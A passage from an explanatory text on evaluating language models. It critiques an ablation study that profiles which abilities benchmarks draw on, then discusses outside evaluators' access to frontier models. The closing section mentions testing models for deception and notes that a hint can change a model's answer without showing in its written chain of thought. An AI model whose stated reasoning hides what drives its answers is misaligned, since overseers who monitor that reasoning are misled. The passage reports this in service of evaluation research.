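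### Using ablation to check benchmarks

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) used ablations to find out which abilities a benchmark draws on. Because they studied one model at a time, they could in principle separate abilities that improve together across models, which Desai and colleagues could not easily do.

Kim and colleagues chose ten abilities: analogy, common sense about causes, recall of details from a passage, deduction, induction, long-term knowledge, quantitative reasoning, relations between entities, spatial reasoning and temporal reasoning. For each one they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They ranked the weights in the feed-forward blocks by their importance for those questions, much as Kum and colleagues did for code, then zeroed the top 1.024% and ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks. The result is an impact score:

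impact = (intact score − score after ablation) / (intact score − chance)

Impact is one minus the retention used earlier for clean failures. An impact of 0 means the benchmark score didn't change, and an impact of 1 means it fell to chance. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Abilities with the largest impact | Impact of the ability one would expect |
|---|---|---|
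| GSM8K (school maths) | Long-term knowledge, 0.091; relations between entities, 0.087 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.060 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Common sense, 0.033; temporal reasoning, 0.033 | Deduction, 0.019 |
| CommonsenseQA | Induction, 0.064; spatial reasoning, 0.056 | Common sense, 0.026 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069; deduction, 0.068 | Deduction, 0.068 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Relations between entities, 0.328; common sense, 0.273 | None of the ten |

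Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which ones. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the ablation for common sense tied for the smallest effect of the ten ablations. They also conclude that programming benchmarks require an especially broad range of abilities, which would help explain why narrow training improves scores on them only modestly.

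These experiments are weak evidence that the names are misleading, though they may well be. The main results include no control ablation, and most of the impacts are small. In the experiments by Kum and colleagues, a control that zeroed 24 million weights in a Llama model of the same size lowered the GSM8K score from 81.5 to 74.5, an impact of 0.086. Kim and colleagues zeroed about 58 million, and their impacts on GSM8K ranged from 0.044 to 0.091. The comparison is rough because the two experiments chose their weights differently, but the whole maths profile could reflect general damage. The HumanEval profile is harder to attribute to general damage, since its impacts ranged from 0.047 to 0.328 although every ablation removed the same number of weights.

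It is also unclear whether each ablation removed the intended ability. All ten sets of questions came from one AI model and used the same multiple-choice format, so weights that help with that format could rank highly for every ability. Unlike Kum and colleagues, Kim and colleagues did not exclude weights that also mattered for other material. When they compared two of the ablations on GSM8K, the one meant to remove recall of details lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 73.5%, while the one meant to remove quantitative reasoning lowered it only to 74.2%.

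The human check on the questions was more reassuring. Ten volunteers in their twenties, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, chose the intended ability for 92.2% of the items they saw. This shows that the questions appear to test the right ability, but not that a model needs that ability to answer them. If a model can use a cue instead, the ablation will target the parts that process the cue.

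Kim and colleagues zeroed weights only in the feed-forward blocks, because zeroing them in the attention heads as well cut the model's GSM8K score to about 10% and turned its answers into loops of meaningless arithmetic. With only the feed-forward blocks damaged, the model stayed fluent but made mistakes. When asked how long someone walks in five working days if she walks for five minutes in each of eight hours a day, it answered 12,000 minutes instead of 200. Sparing the attention heads was a sensible way to keep the model working, but they carry information from one token to another, so the method probably misses much of what the model uses to recall a detail from a passage.

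The published numbers are also inconsistent. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, removing recall of details lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an impact of 0.33, but the results table lists 0.088. Kim and colleagues also report that some ablations improved LogiQA accuracy by one or two percentage points, and suggest that irrelevant abilities can interfere with a model's performance. But the largest improvement in their table is an impact of −0.0098, which on a four-option test is at most about 0.7 of a percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

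Finally, they compared the Llama model's profiles with those of a Qwen and a Mistral model, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, and they call the profiles broadly consistent because every comparison scored above 0.5. But very different profiles can score that highly. If a benchmark drew equally on all ten abilities in one model and on only five of them in another, the formula would give 0.69.

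Researchers could fix most of these weaknesses by adding matched control ablations, dropping the weights that appear on several lists, and using new questions in a different format to check that each ablation damages its target ability most. The method would then be useful for testing whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Because it would depend on the diagnostic questions, researchers would still have to establish construct validity.

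### Who can look inside

Few people can get both kinds of evidence for the same model, so the choice between them is partly theoretical. Most published ablations use models that anyone can download, often with no more than about eight billion parameters. Outsiders can usually study the strongest commercial models only by giving them tasks. Companies can look inside their own models, as Anthropic did when it studied how Claude represents the Golden Gate Bridge and how it adds numbers, but they choose which results to publish.

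Some outside evaluators get more access to models than the public does. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of its models, starting with GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed how well it could work alone on long tasks, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. These assessments, which include METR's time horizon, measure what the model does.

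METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on wider access. Each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR also drew on an embedded red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for weaknesses. METR could publish only the private information that each company approved.

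None of the listed access includes permission to ablate a model. Raw chains of thought are valuable, but they are still outputs, and Konigsberg cites experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In principle, a company could let an evaluator working inside it choose which parts to disable and which tests to run, then carry out the ablation on its own computers so that the weights never left the company. Embedded evaluators can supply this kind of evidence only if their agreements let them alter the model as well as prompt it.
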